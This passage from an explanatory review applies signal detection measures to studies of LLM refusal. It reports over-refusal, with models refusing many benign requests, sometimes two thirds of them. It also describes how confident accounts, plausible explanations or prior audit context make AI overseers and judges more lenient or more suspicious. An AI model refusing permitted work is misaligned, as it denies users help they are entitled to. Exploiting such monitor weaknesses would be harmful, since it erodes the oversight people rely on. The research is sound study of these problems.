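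Gupta and Tanwisuth ran this experiment on 13 models. They varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user writes anything. Their 72 prompts fall into eight families, each giving the model a different priority: helping directly (Answer), preventing harm (Refuse), resolving doubts about intent (Clarify), answering only on sufficient information (Evidence), offering whatever part of the help is harmless (Safe Help), putting the operator's instructions above the user's (Hierarchy), ignoring commands inside quoted documents (Source Isolation), and treating harmful text as material to classify or summarise (Transform).

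Each prompt family has three levels of clarity. A vague Refuse prompt reads "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit one states what to refuse, and a third version adds a fallback for uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe questions. The unsafe requests included 400 from HarmBench, a public collection, and 200 from XSTest, which also supplied the safe questions.

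The table shows how much of the variation in d′ and c each factor accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors (a measure called partial eta squared).

| Factor | Share of variation in d′ | Share of variation in c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

Refuse prompts gave the lowest average c, at .302, and Answer prompts the highest, at .553. All 13 models had a lower c under Refuse prompts than under Answer prompts. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, a model with a c of .302 refuses about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, while a model with a c of .553 refuses about 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones.

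The prompts also changed sensitivity. Average d′ was 2.46 under Answer prompts, 2.28 under Clarify prompts and 2.25 under Evidence prompts. The largest of these differences is 0.21, and the two values of c differ by 0.25, but the prompts moved the threshold more than twice as far as they moved sensitivity. This is because a change of 0.25 in c moves z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25 each, while a change of 0.21 in d′ moves them apart by 0.21 in total, or about 0.1 each, so the change in c should be compared with half the change in d′. The differences in d′ also varied in direction from model to model, so an operator can't count on any family of prompts to improve a particular model's sensitivity.

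Switching models matters far more. The researchers found a d′ of 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. At a c of 0.4, the first model would refuse 54% of unsafe requests and 19% of safe ones, while the second would refuse 87% and 3%.

Clearer instructions lowered c from .506 (vague) to .435 (explicit) and .363 (explicit with a fallback), meaning models were readier to refuse. d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). Much of the change in c could come from added instructions to refuse rather than from clarity itself. The vague Answer prompts don't mention refusal, whereas one of the fallback versions includes "If it is clearly harmful, refuse", and most of the other families gain a similar clause.

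### What the models did instead of refusing

Gupta and Tanwisuth also sorted about 2.4 million replies into six response policies to see what the models did when they didn't refuse. Each family of prompts made its intended policy more common, but seldom dominant.

| Response policy | Under its own family of prompts | Under the other families |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| Clarification | 47.4% | 32.3% |
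| Refusal | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Hierarchy preservation | 9.12% | 1.32% |
| Safe help | 6.75% | 2.77% |
| Source isolation | 0.96% | 0.23% |

Refusals are rare here partly because three quarters of the requests in the full set come from IHEval, a test of conflicting instructions. The researchers left these requests out when they calculated d′ and c.

The large share of clarifying questions makes c harder to interpret. A clarifying question to the embezzler counts as a miss, so a prompt that turns refusals into questions makes a model look more permissive than it is. Part of a difference in c between two families may therefore come from whether the models refuse or ask a question.

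The labels are also shaky. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, assigned them after seeing only the reply, and it was one of the 13 models under test. One human rater labelled 105 replies and agreed with the automated label on 72 of them (68.6%). Agreement was good for compliance (35 of 38) and refusal (18 of 21) but poor for safe help (5 of 27), most of which the automated judge had called compliance. Because d′ and c depend only on whether a reply is a refusal, the labels suit that analysis better than the overall agreement suggests. But the judge had called six of the safe-help replies refusals, and the rater saw replies only from the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

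Those three models answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each because of the cost. The researchers repeated the analysis with all 13 models on the same 28 requests, and prompt family still accounted for more of the variation in c (.215) than in d′ (.060). The finding about prompts therefore doesn't depend on the unequal samples. The ranking of models is less certain because only eight of the 28 requests are unsafe. Gemini's d′ of 4.08, the highest in the study, is based on very few cases, however many times the researchers repeated them.

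The study did not measure any ROC curves either. For each model, the researchers averaged d′ across prompts and drew the curve implied by that average, assuming equal spreads. Gemma-4-31B's AUC of 0.984 is therefore derived from its d′ and does not independently support it.

### When one model checks another's work

Developers increasingly have one model check another's output, and the checker usually sees some account of how the work was done. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a confident account makes the checker more likely to approve bad work, using five models as checkers and 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews.

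In one task, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville and requires a low price, good food and good service. An assistant recommends either Le Sel, which meets all three criteria, or Chateau West, which is too expensive. The overseer sees the candidates and seven review excerpts, including a complaint about an "$80 substandard meal", and must accept or reject the recommendation. Rejecting Chateau West is a hit and rejecting Le Sel is a false alarm.

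The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work across four levels: no account, a four-line summary, a walkthrough of every criterion, and the same walkthrough with an added claim to have double-checked one criterion. When the recommendation was faulty, that claim was about the criterion the restaurant failed. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. They ran every combination three times and obtained 4,551 usable judgments.

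The overseers were not lulled. Across all of them, the hit rate was 99.3% without an account and 100% with the most detailed one. The false-alarm rate is what changed:

| Overseer | Unlabelled reviews: no account → fullest account | Labelled reviews: no account → fullest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
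| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear rise |

Each step towards a fuller account multiplied the odds of rejecting correct work by 1.44 (95% interval 1.28 to 1.63). Length alone doesn't explain the effect, since the longest account produced no more false alarms than the second longest. The increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be due to chance, though a modest effect could easily go undetected with 19 tasks.

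Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the criterion but did not change sensitivity. The pooled results fit this conclusion, since c fell from −0.94 to −1.58 while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The conclusion doesn't fit Qwen, the most susceptible overseer, whose reported c values (−1.29 and −2.05) and false-alarm rates imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7.

Even so, Qwen may not have become a worse judge. The same figures imply that it rejected all the faulty recommendations both with and without the account. Because this rate is again saturated, a lower threshold alone would have produced the same results, so they don't show whether d′ fell or stayed the same.

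### Hits for the right reason

Qwen rejected almost everything, so its hits alone are weak evidence of detection. Chen and colleagues therefore counted right-reason hits, in which the overseer rejects a faulty recommendation and names the criterion it violates. These made up 98.1% of all hits, and the share hardly varied with how detailed the account was. With three criteria, an overseer that named one at random would be right about a third of the time.

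Right-reason hits are better evidence of preserved judgment here than d′, because a stated reason is still informative when the yes-or-no answer has stopped varying. The measure also applies readily to wrongdoing. A monitor that flags the embezzler's ledger because of the concealed transfer has detected the embezzlement, while one that flags it because the file mentions an audit has not, yet both count as hits. However, right-reason hits do not measure false alarms. An overseer can correctly identify every expensive restaurant and still invent objections to the cheap ones.

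The researchers therefore examined the reasons given for all 934 false alarms. In about 60% of those without labels, the overseer said it could not tell which restaurant a review described, a reason that never appeared once labels were added. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it. In most of the others, it cited supposed evidence against the restaurant. Two model judges sorted the reasons and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.89) and fairly well with two human annotators, but the reason an overseer states may not be the real cause of its decision.

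Labelling the reviews reduced the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues treat this as undoing part of the shift in criterion, but it could just as well be a gain in sensitivity, because a label is evidence. An overseer told that the $80 meal was at Chateau West has better grounds for accepting Le Sel. Similarly, a monitor would have better grounds for clearing the bookkeeper if it could match the trustees' letter to the right transfer. Because the hit rate was at its ceiling, the results can't distinguish the two explanations. In either case, an operator who can identify what each piece of evidence refers to should do so.

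Qwen, the worst overseer, reported almost the same average confidence when it wrongly rejected correct work (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted it (94.9), so its confidence ratings would not have helped identify those mistakes. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it was wrong, so sending its low-confidence rejections to a person could catch some of its mistakes.

### Context that makes judges lenient

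More explanation does not always make a judge more suspicious. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models that process images to judge answers to questions about charts, medical scans and other pictures. They kept the image, question and answer the same, and added or removed an explanation supporting the answer.

On average, a plain explanation reduced the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. The threshold moved towards acceptance by 0.39, while d′ rose by less than 0.1, which was within the margin of error. Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed that the judges were missing many more errors. Arguments that deliberately used persuasive techniques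 had no more effect than plain explanations.

In one control, text formatted like an explanation but with no content moved the threshold slightly the other way. In another, an explanation taken from a different question moved it strongly towards rejection in all 14 models. The judges were therefore responding to support for the particular answer, not to the presence of extra text.

The two studies may have reached opposite results because they added different kinds of text. Chen and colleagues' accounts contain claims that the assistant checked each criterion, which gives a wary overseer more to doubt. Cai and colleagues' explanations give reasons for the answer, which the judges had to compare with a picture that many judges read poorly. No one has tested both kinds of text on the same task, so this is a guess.

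A model's own earlier work can have a similar effect. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three models on checking mathematical solutions, sometimes after a conversation in which the same model had audited and repaired a different solution. With that history, false-alarm rates were 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length, across all three models and all five wordings of the task. Compared with no history, c also moved away from flagging in all 15 combinations of model and wording. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of these changes in c remained significant, but none of the changes in d′ did.

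Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn against reading this as proof that sensitivity stayed the same. Their standard error for a change in d′ is twice that for a change in c, so a change in d′ must be twice as large to count as significant. This difference is partly a matter of scale, as the comparison of units above suggests. But their caution is justified, because d′ rose in all but two of the 15 combinations. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rates under the main wording imply that c rose from about −0.22 to −0.15 and d′ from 2.23 to 2.32. The increase in d′, halved to match the scale of c, is not much smaller than the change in c.

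The leniency was also welcome in this case. One of the researchers examined 50 of the false alarms that Ministral-3-14B had raised without the history, and 41 were simply wrong. An unintended shift in threshold can still be an improvement if the original threshold was poor.

### Does bias move without sensitivity?

All these analyses assume that a change in bias alone will move c and leave d′ unchanged. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this assumption by changing things that should affect only bias. Six open-weight models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and each was tested before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Laubrock compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers to get a graded score for every text, so d′ could be calculated from the AUC without depending on the threshold.

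| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two possible answers reversed | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| A sentence added giving the share as 50% | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The averages ignore the direction of each change, so chance alone would put them somewhat above zero. In many comparisons, c could not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, the stated share reliably changed c in all 14 and d′ in three.

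The assumption therefore holds approximately, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. Many of the models had a d′ near or below zero, so they could barely do the task and had little sensitivity to lose. A model with a d′ of 2.4 for harmful requests might behave differently. A stray change of 0.14 also matters when the effect under study is small. Laubrock responded by averaging over both answer orders and comparing models only on identical prompts, which is sensible for refusal tests too.

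The middle row of the table gives reason not to quote a model's criterion as a fixed trait. Changing only the order of the options, from "human or AI" to "AI or human", moved c three times as far as switching between Gupta and Tanwisuth's Refuse and Answer prompts. One untrained model, OLMo 2, labelled 89% of the short chat messages as AI with one order and none with the other.

Laubrock also checked whether the models responded to the stated share as Bayes' rule requires. Raising the share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of the answer "AI" for every text. Before assistant training, the models' log-odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After it, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, up to about four times the correct amount. An operator who tells an assistant that most users are honest may therefore get a much larger change than the statement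 warrants. The size of the shift also depends on the wording. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, Gemma 3 4B's shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61.

### Temperature is not a threshold

Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. It seems a convenient way to move a threshold, because it changes how the model turns its internal scores into words without changing the scores for a given text. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this idea on three models with seven to eight billion parameters, which answered factual questions at seven temperatures in 168,000 trials. The "signal" is a correct answer, and the evidence is the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer.

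Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 changed c, as expected, but it also raised the AUC by between 0.071 and 0.146. Before collecting any data, Cacioli had set 0.016 as the largest difference that would count as no change. The AUC rose because the probabilities of right and wrong answers moved further apart, not because the models became more knowledgeable. One model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest.

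Temperature changes the answer itself, so the analogy with a threshold fails. A juror who hears a new definition of reasonable doubt still judges the same evidence, but a model at a new temperature writes a different answer, which then has to be judged as a different case. For refusals, the user's request stays the same, but the reply can still change in ways that no threshold describes. For example, at a high temperature the model might start to refuse and then end up helping.

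Cacioli also measured the slope of the z-ROC, which the equal-spread formula for d′ assumes to be 1. The slopes ran from 0.52 to 0.84, so the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones. If refusals have similar slopes, a pure change of threshold will look like a small change in sensitivity. With a slope of b,

change in d′ = [2(1 − b)/(1 + b)] × change in c.

With a slope of 0.6, raising c by 0.25 raises d′ by about 0.13 even though the model stays on the same ROC curve. That is more than half of the largest gap in d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth report between families of prompts. In their results on clarity, c fell by 0.14, which would have lowered d′ by 0.07 with a slope of 0.6, but d′ rose slightly. Without a measured slope, though, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ between two prompts is not good evidence that either improves judgment.

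In a smaller exploratory test, Cacioli asked the models to be cautious. This moved c by at most 0.11 but reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Instructions meant to change only a model's threshold can evidently reduce its sensitivity as well.

### What a change of prompt can prove

When the same model gets the same requests under two prompts, the change in the prompt must have caused any reliable difference in its responses. Benchmark rankings provide weaker evidence about causes. But the difference is caused by the whole change in wording, which may include more than the researchers intended, as with Gupta and Tanwisuth's fallback clauses. Testing several wordings of each instruction helps guard against this. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that, for one model, one comparison was significant under the main wording but under none of the other four.

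The criterion c describes only the model's replies, so these experiments also don't show whether a prompt changed how the model weighs a request or only what it writes afterwards.

To show that a prompt leaves sensitivity unchanged, researchers should state in advance how large a change would matter, as Cacioli did, and then show that the data exclude a change that large. A non-significant result is not enough. They also need cases hard enough to avoid saturation, and Chen and colleagues' faulty recommendations were too easy.

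Only Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment involves harmful requests. A model can read the price of a meal in Nashville in the text, but whether a bookkeeper is stealing often depends on her intentions or on a letter the model has never seen. Developers have also trained models at length to refuse help with crimes, but not to reject restaurants. Judging whether a person wrote a text involves no victim or suspect, and many of Laubrock's models could hardly do it. Surrounding text can probably move the threshold for wrongdoing too, since it has moved the threshold in every one of these tasks. The size and direction of the shift are much less likely to carry over, because they already differ between kinds of judging task.

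A direct test would be to attach the same long account of careful checking to both the honest ledger and the embezzler's. A monitor that behaved like Chen and colleagues' Qwen would then report honest bookkeepers more often, while one that behaved like Cai and colleagues' judges would clear embezzlers more often.

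## Experiments that change the model by training or steering

A developer whose model refuses too many honest bookkeepers can retrain it or alter its internal activations while it runs. Most of the many published methods for doing this reduce false refusals. A higher threshold for refusing would do that too, so the question is whether any of these methods also improves discrimination.

### A test with computed answers

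Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, ran the cleanest experiment of this kind, although it concerns when to use a tool and not wrongdoing. Each question in their test, FLIPACT, describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice. Many of the questions come in groups of four, called quads, which cross two tools with two situations:

| | Humidifier | Industrial dehumidifier |
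|---|---|---|
| The room is very dry | Yes (+2) | No (−3) |
| The room is dangerously wet | No (−2) | Yes (+3) |

Answering any of the four questions requires the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the room needs. A model that approves of humidifiers regardless of the room's condition gets half of its humidifier questions wrong.

The numbers in brackets are evidence scores, which a rule computes. The state of the room is a number v, with 0 as normal, −2 as very dry and +3 as dangerously wet. The tool changes v by an amount m, and the score is how much closer to normal the room ends up:

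ΔU = |v| − |v + m|.

The humidifier adds 2, so in the very dry room ΔU = 2 − 0 = 2. The dehumidifier subtracts 3, which gives 2 − 5 = −3. The right answer is Yes whenever ΔU is above zero.

For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of Yes answers at each score:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ))).

The slope a measures sensitivity, because a model that separates good uses from bad ones has a steep curve. The criterion is τ, the point where the curve reaches one half. A positive τ means the model is biased against acting.

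Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models. With reasoning switched off, 21 of them had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of those 21 were biased against acting. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, but size did not set the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, with the same number of parameters, had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10.

The signs of the τ values are more reliable than the exact values. The models responded to whether an action helped or harmed but not to how much, so their answers form something closer to a step than a smooth curve. For nine of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers never reached one half, so τ is an extrapolation. τ also behaves like c divided by d′, so it moves towards zero when a model becomes more sensitive, even if c stays the same.

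Some of the apparent reluctance was a bias toward answering "No". The researchers asked 16 models whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting, and four still mostly answered "No". The other 12 remained reluctant to act after the researchers corrected for this bias.

### Moving the criterion on purpose

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while the model runs. To find the vector, Dong and colleagues trained a probe to predict the model's own Yes and No answers from its activations, without using the correct answers. They then added the vector at one layer and tested five models on When2Call, a benchmark that tests decisions about whether to call a software tool. All five became more likely to call a tool. The older of the two Mistral releases called the tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and its accuracy fell by three percentage points.

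Of the 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four of those also passed every control. One control required a model to move at least three times as far as it did with a random vector of the same length. The researchers chose the steering strength from those that kept sensitivity (d′) within 25% of its original value, so the results can't independently show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged.

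Distillation gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained an unsteered copy of each model to reproduce the steered copy's probabilities for the answer word, which puts the shift into the model's weights. Separately, they trained the same models on the correct answers. The table lists a, τ and accuracy on questions whose situations and tools did not appear in training.

| Model | Before | After distillation | After training on correct answers |
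|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33, 60% | 0.55, −2.11, 64% | 1.09, −0.02, 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88, 65% | 0.73, +0.86, 70% | 1.22, +0.18, 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36, +2.17, 59% | 0.35, +0.30, 61% | 1.56, −0.41, 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, +3.47, 59% | 0.42, +0.19, 62% | 1.16, +0.08, 79% |

Distillation moved the criterion of all four models, though the change for Gemma fell just short of significance. It did not significantly change any model's sensitivity. An equivalence test put the change in a within ±0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but was inconclusive for the other two models. On five other benchmarks, every distilled model's AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

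Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity on FLIPACT and also moved the criterion close to zero. But the models did not become better at deciding when to act in general, since on other benchmarks they did no better than after training on shuffled answers.

The distilled shift carried over to outside benchmarks, with c moving towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Balanced accuracy rose, by up to six points, in every case where the model had been too reluctant to act. Where the model had been too ready to act, accuracy mostly fell, usually by less than five points but by almost ten for Mistral on one benchmark. On that benchmark, Mistral already acted in nearly every case that called for action, so the shift could add little except false alarms.

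Much of this shift was again a preference for a word, this time "Yes". On FLIPACT, distillation made Qwen3-8B choose to act 30 points more often under the original wording, but 11 points less often when "Yes" meant not acting. On the two benchmarks without a "Yes" answer, c moved by only 0.04 to 0.21, compared with up to 1.97 on the others.

### How a moved threshold can raise d′

On QuestBench, another of the benchmarks, the model judges whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose by 0.72, which would normally count as a large improvement, but its AUC fell by 0.012. The model had become much more likely to answer Yes and no better at judging. Its d′ rose because the formula assumes that the evidence varies equally among both kinds of problem, when it varied more among those that lacked information.

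Two operating points allow a rough check for this problem. If only the threshold moved, both points lie on the same z-ROC, and the line between them has its slope:

slope = [z(H after) − z(H before)] / [z(FA after) − z(FA before)].

For Qwen3-8B on QuestBench, the slope calculated from Dong and colleagues' figures was 1.44, and the slope they had fitted to the model before distillation was 1.42, so a moved threshold explains the change almost perfectly. On three other benchmarks, the calculated slope was within about 0.3 of the fitted one. The check fails when the threshold, c, hardly moves. On When2Call, where c changed by only 0.05, the calculated slope was 0.20 and the fitted slope was 1.00.

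The z-ROC slopes reported so far, from these benchmarks and from Cacioli's temperature experiment, range from 0.52 to 1.42. A calculated slope in or near that range is consistent with a moved threshold. If hits rise while false alarms fall, the slope is negative and discrimination has improved. A slope near zero means false alarms fell a great deal while hits fell only a little, which is also hard to explain by a moved threshold. None of the measured slopes comes from a refusal test, so the range is only a guide.

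### Pushing look-alikes apart

Lu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that models refuse harmless prompts because they process them much like toxic ones. To separate the two, they add a preliminary training stage called contrastive refinement. This stage uses 500 toxic prompts and the 250 safe questions from XSTest, and pushes the activations for the two kinds apart at a middle layer, most strongly for the pairs that are hardest to separate. The model then undergoes ordinary safety training on 20,000 everyday examples and 1,000 refusals.

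| Model | False refusals on OR-Bench: without → with refinement | Safe replies to harmful prompts: without → with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% → 17% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% |

These figures can't give a sound d′. The harmful prompts come from five other collections, so they differ from the benign ones in much more than harm. A guard classifier also scored the replies to the harmful prompts as safe or unsafe, instead of recording whether the model refused. Lu and colleagues plot both rates on XSTest, where the harmful and benign questions do resemble each other, but they had trained on its safe half.

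The figures are still evidence against a mere change in the threshold for refusing, because the smallest model gave fewer false refusals and more safe replies. An existing steering method applied to the same model reduced false refusals to 13% but also reduced safe replies from 72% to 65%, as a higher threshold would.

The larger models lost a point or two of safety, which is less than a threshold change alone would predict. If Llama-3-8B had only raised its refusal threshold enough to cut false refusals from 41% to 15%, its safe replies should have dropped to about 75% with a z-ROC slope of 1, or 86% with a slope of 0.5. They dropped only to 91%. This prediction assumes that safe replies track refusals and that the underlying distributions are normal. Many of the harmful prompts may also be so blatant that the model would refuse them at either threshold.

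The extra 250 questions alone do not explain the result. When the researchers added them to the ordinary safety training instead, false refusals on OR-Bench fell to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 41% for Llama and rose to 31% for the smallest model. Refinement also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by a point or two.

### Giving reasons without refusing

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) suspected that the stock phrases in safety training cause problems. A typical training answer to a harmful request begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explains why the request is dangerous. Kim and Kim trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only which parts of the answers to the harmful requests they kept. The table shows results for two of the models.

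| Model | Answers in training | Harmful requests not helped (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) | Benign requests not helped (XSTest, OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal and reason | 98%, 98% | 61%, 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason only | 98%, 94% | 29%, 40% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal and reason | 99%, 100% | 51%, 45% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason only | 96%, 94% | 25%, 23% |

The harmful and benign prompts again come from unrelated collections, so we cannot report a sound d′. But the collections are the same for both kinds of training, so the slope check still applies. For Mistral on AdvBench and XSTest, it gives 0.82, well within the usual range. On this evidence, training on reasons alone may only have raised the threshold for refusing.

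Results on harder harmful prompts are evidence against a higher threshold. On four collections that include disguised requests, the models trained on reasons alone complied 20% (Llama) and 15% (Mistral) of the time, compared with 21% and 16% for the models trained on full refusals. A higher threshold should have let noticeably more of these requests through. But well-disguised requests might look innocent enough to fall below either threshold, so raising it would change little.

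Kim and Kim also tested why the stock phrase matters by putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason. This raised Llama's false refusal rate on XSTest from 29% to 56%, nearly as high as with a real refusal statement. Using fifteen differently worded refusal statements gave a rate of 45%, so part of the increase comes from repeating one fixed opening.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the refusal statement only where the harmful request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while its compliance with the "drug", "kill" and "steal" questions hardly changed. A general change in readiness to refuse would have affected all four. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance with those questions fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other words the researchers chose.

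The content of the reason also matters. When each reason named the requested act instead of referring to "this kind of behavior", Llama failed to help with only 20% of the XSTest questions but still withheld help on 96% of AdvBench.

### Selective refusal in Arabic

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts using one human-written benchmark, AraSafe, which has 1,254 harmful prompts and 10,823 benign ones. d′ and c are meaningful here because the prompts come from the same source and the same judge scored every reply, although the prompts are not matched pairs. The researchers trained five models on mixtures of helpful answers and refusals. From each model's runs that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts, they kept the one with the fewest false refusals.

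| Model | Before: H / FA | d′ | c | After: H / FA | d′ | c | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2 / 19.4 | 1.95 | −0.11 | 92.3 / 16.5 | 2.40 | −0.23 | Negative |
| Fanar-9B | 74.7 / 28.8 | 1.23 | −0.05 | 90.0 / 14.0 | 2.36 | −0.10 | Negative |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 2.08 | +0.21 | 92.8 / 22.0 | 2.23 | −0.34 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 1.87 | +0.38 | 92.8 / 22.6 | 2.21 | −0.35 | 1.6 |
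| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 1.91 | +0.43 | 92.4 / 18.6 | 2.33 | −0.27 | 1.8 |

ALLaM and Fanar refused more harmful prompts and fewer benign ones, so they discriminated better on this benchmark. The other three refused more of both. A lower threshold would explain Llama's figures. The slopes implied for the two Qwen models are somewhat outside the range measured elsewhere, which suggests a modest gain in discrimination, but the evidence is inconclusive without their actual z-ROC slopes.

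Even if Qwen2.5-7B did improve, the helpful answers were not the reason. In a separate run, Zbib and colleagues trained it on refusals alone:

| Training steps | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 8.2% | 1.92 | +0.43 |
| 10 | 92.0% | 18.4% | 2.31 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 98.0% | 38.6% | 2.34 | −0.88 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 65.6% | 2.35 | −1.57 |

After ten steps, the model's two rates were almost the same as with the selected mixture. Over the next ten steps, d′ did not change but c fell by 1.3, and the model ended up refusing two thirds of benign prompts. So for this model, the helpful answers kept the threshold from falling further but did not improve discrimination.

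Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, moved the thresholds of two models in opposite directions. It changed Qwen2.5-7B's c from −0.27 to −0.08 and Llama's from −0.34 to −0.64 when applied after the mixed training. Their d′ rose by only 0.02 and 0.03, while d′ fell by about 0.2 in both ALLaM and Qwen2.5-3B. A developer who reused one model's recipe on another could get the opposite of the intended effect.

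The values of d′ in this study are probably too high. Human annotators checked 300 replies, and the automated judge agreed with their final labels on 88.7%. On a balanced part of that sample, the judge's labels give a d′ of 1.88 and the human labels give 1.46. That difference is as large as the gains for ALLaM and the Qwen models. The gains would still hold if the judge erred in the same way before and after training, but the researchers did not test this separately.

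The improvements also carried over only partly to Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. On a separate set of prompts, the original Fanar had a d′ of 3.07 in standard Arabic but only 1.68 in Arabizi. The mixed training, which took its harmful prompts from standard Arabic, raised the Arabizi d′ to 2.04, but the model still refused only 53% of harmful Arabizi prompts. The judge was also less accurate on Arabizi, where its labels matched the human labels 77.5% of the time.

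### Training on benign twins

López-Ávila and colleagues had the best material for measuring discrimination, because they tested on 1,539 matched pairs of political prompts. In their main comparison, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts. They also trained one version on 4,986 benign twins of such prompts, to keep its answers to them close to the original model's. Adding the twins reduced the false-alarm rate from 32.94% to 4.16% and the hit rate from 91.88% to 87.72%.

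Without the twins,

d′ = z(0.9188) − z(0.3294) = 1.40 − (−0.44) = 1.84

c = −½[1.40 + (−0.44)] = −0.48.

With the twins,

d′ = z(0.8772) − z(0.0416) = 1.16 − (−1.73) = 2.89

c = −½[1.16 + (−1.73)] = +0.29.

The model became less ready to refuse and much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones. The slope between the two points is about 0.2. A threshold shift alone could explain this slope only if the evidence varied about five times as much among harmful prompts as among benign ones. If the spreads were equal, raising the threshold enough to cut false refusals to 4% would have reduced the hit rate to 54%.

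The researchers repeated the comparison on a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Both versions of the training included some general helpful answers. When trained without the twins, the model refused 85.3% of the harmful prompts and 82.0% of the benign ones, for a d′ of 0.13. Training with the twins lowered refusals to 81.0% of the harmful prompts and 28.7% of the benign ones, which raised d′ to 1.44.

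The models may have learned something narrow. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, so a model could improve just by learning to answer questions and refuse commands. Adding the twins to Qwen's training alongside general helpful answers left its false refusals on XSTest at 13.2%. As with FLIPACT's correct answers, the training improved judgment on one kind of case.

In the most cautious version of the same project, training on refusals alone raised Qwen's refusals of harmful political prompts from 9% to 85% and cut unsafe replies on three general benchmarks from 26% to 0.1%. It also raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%, a rate few developers would want in a released model. The political prompts and the XSTest questions are too different to combine into a sound d′.

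Training with benign twins therefore improved discrimination, as did the mixed training of ALLaM and Fanar, at least on prompts like those in the tests. Contrastive refinement probably did too, though its benchmarks can't confirm it. A moved threshold explains the results of Llama's mixed training, and of the preference training of Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, as well as better discrimination does. The same was true of the Tülu 3 pipeline whose harm gap rose. The effect of training on reasons alone is unclear, because the results on direct harmful requests fit a moved threshold, while those on disguised requests suggest better discrimination.

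## ROC curves from classifiers, probes and refusal probabilities

Several of the training results above are ambiguous because they include only one operating point per model before training and one after. A full ROC curve would show whether both points lie on the same curve. Drawing one requires a graded score for each request, such as the probability that the model refuses it.

### Five ways to obtain a score

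A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If an evaluator asks it to begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe", the probabilities of those two tokens give a score before the model has written anything. The usual form is the log-odds:

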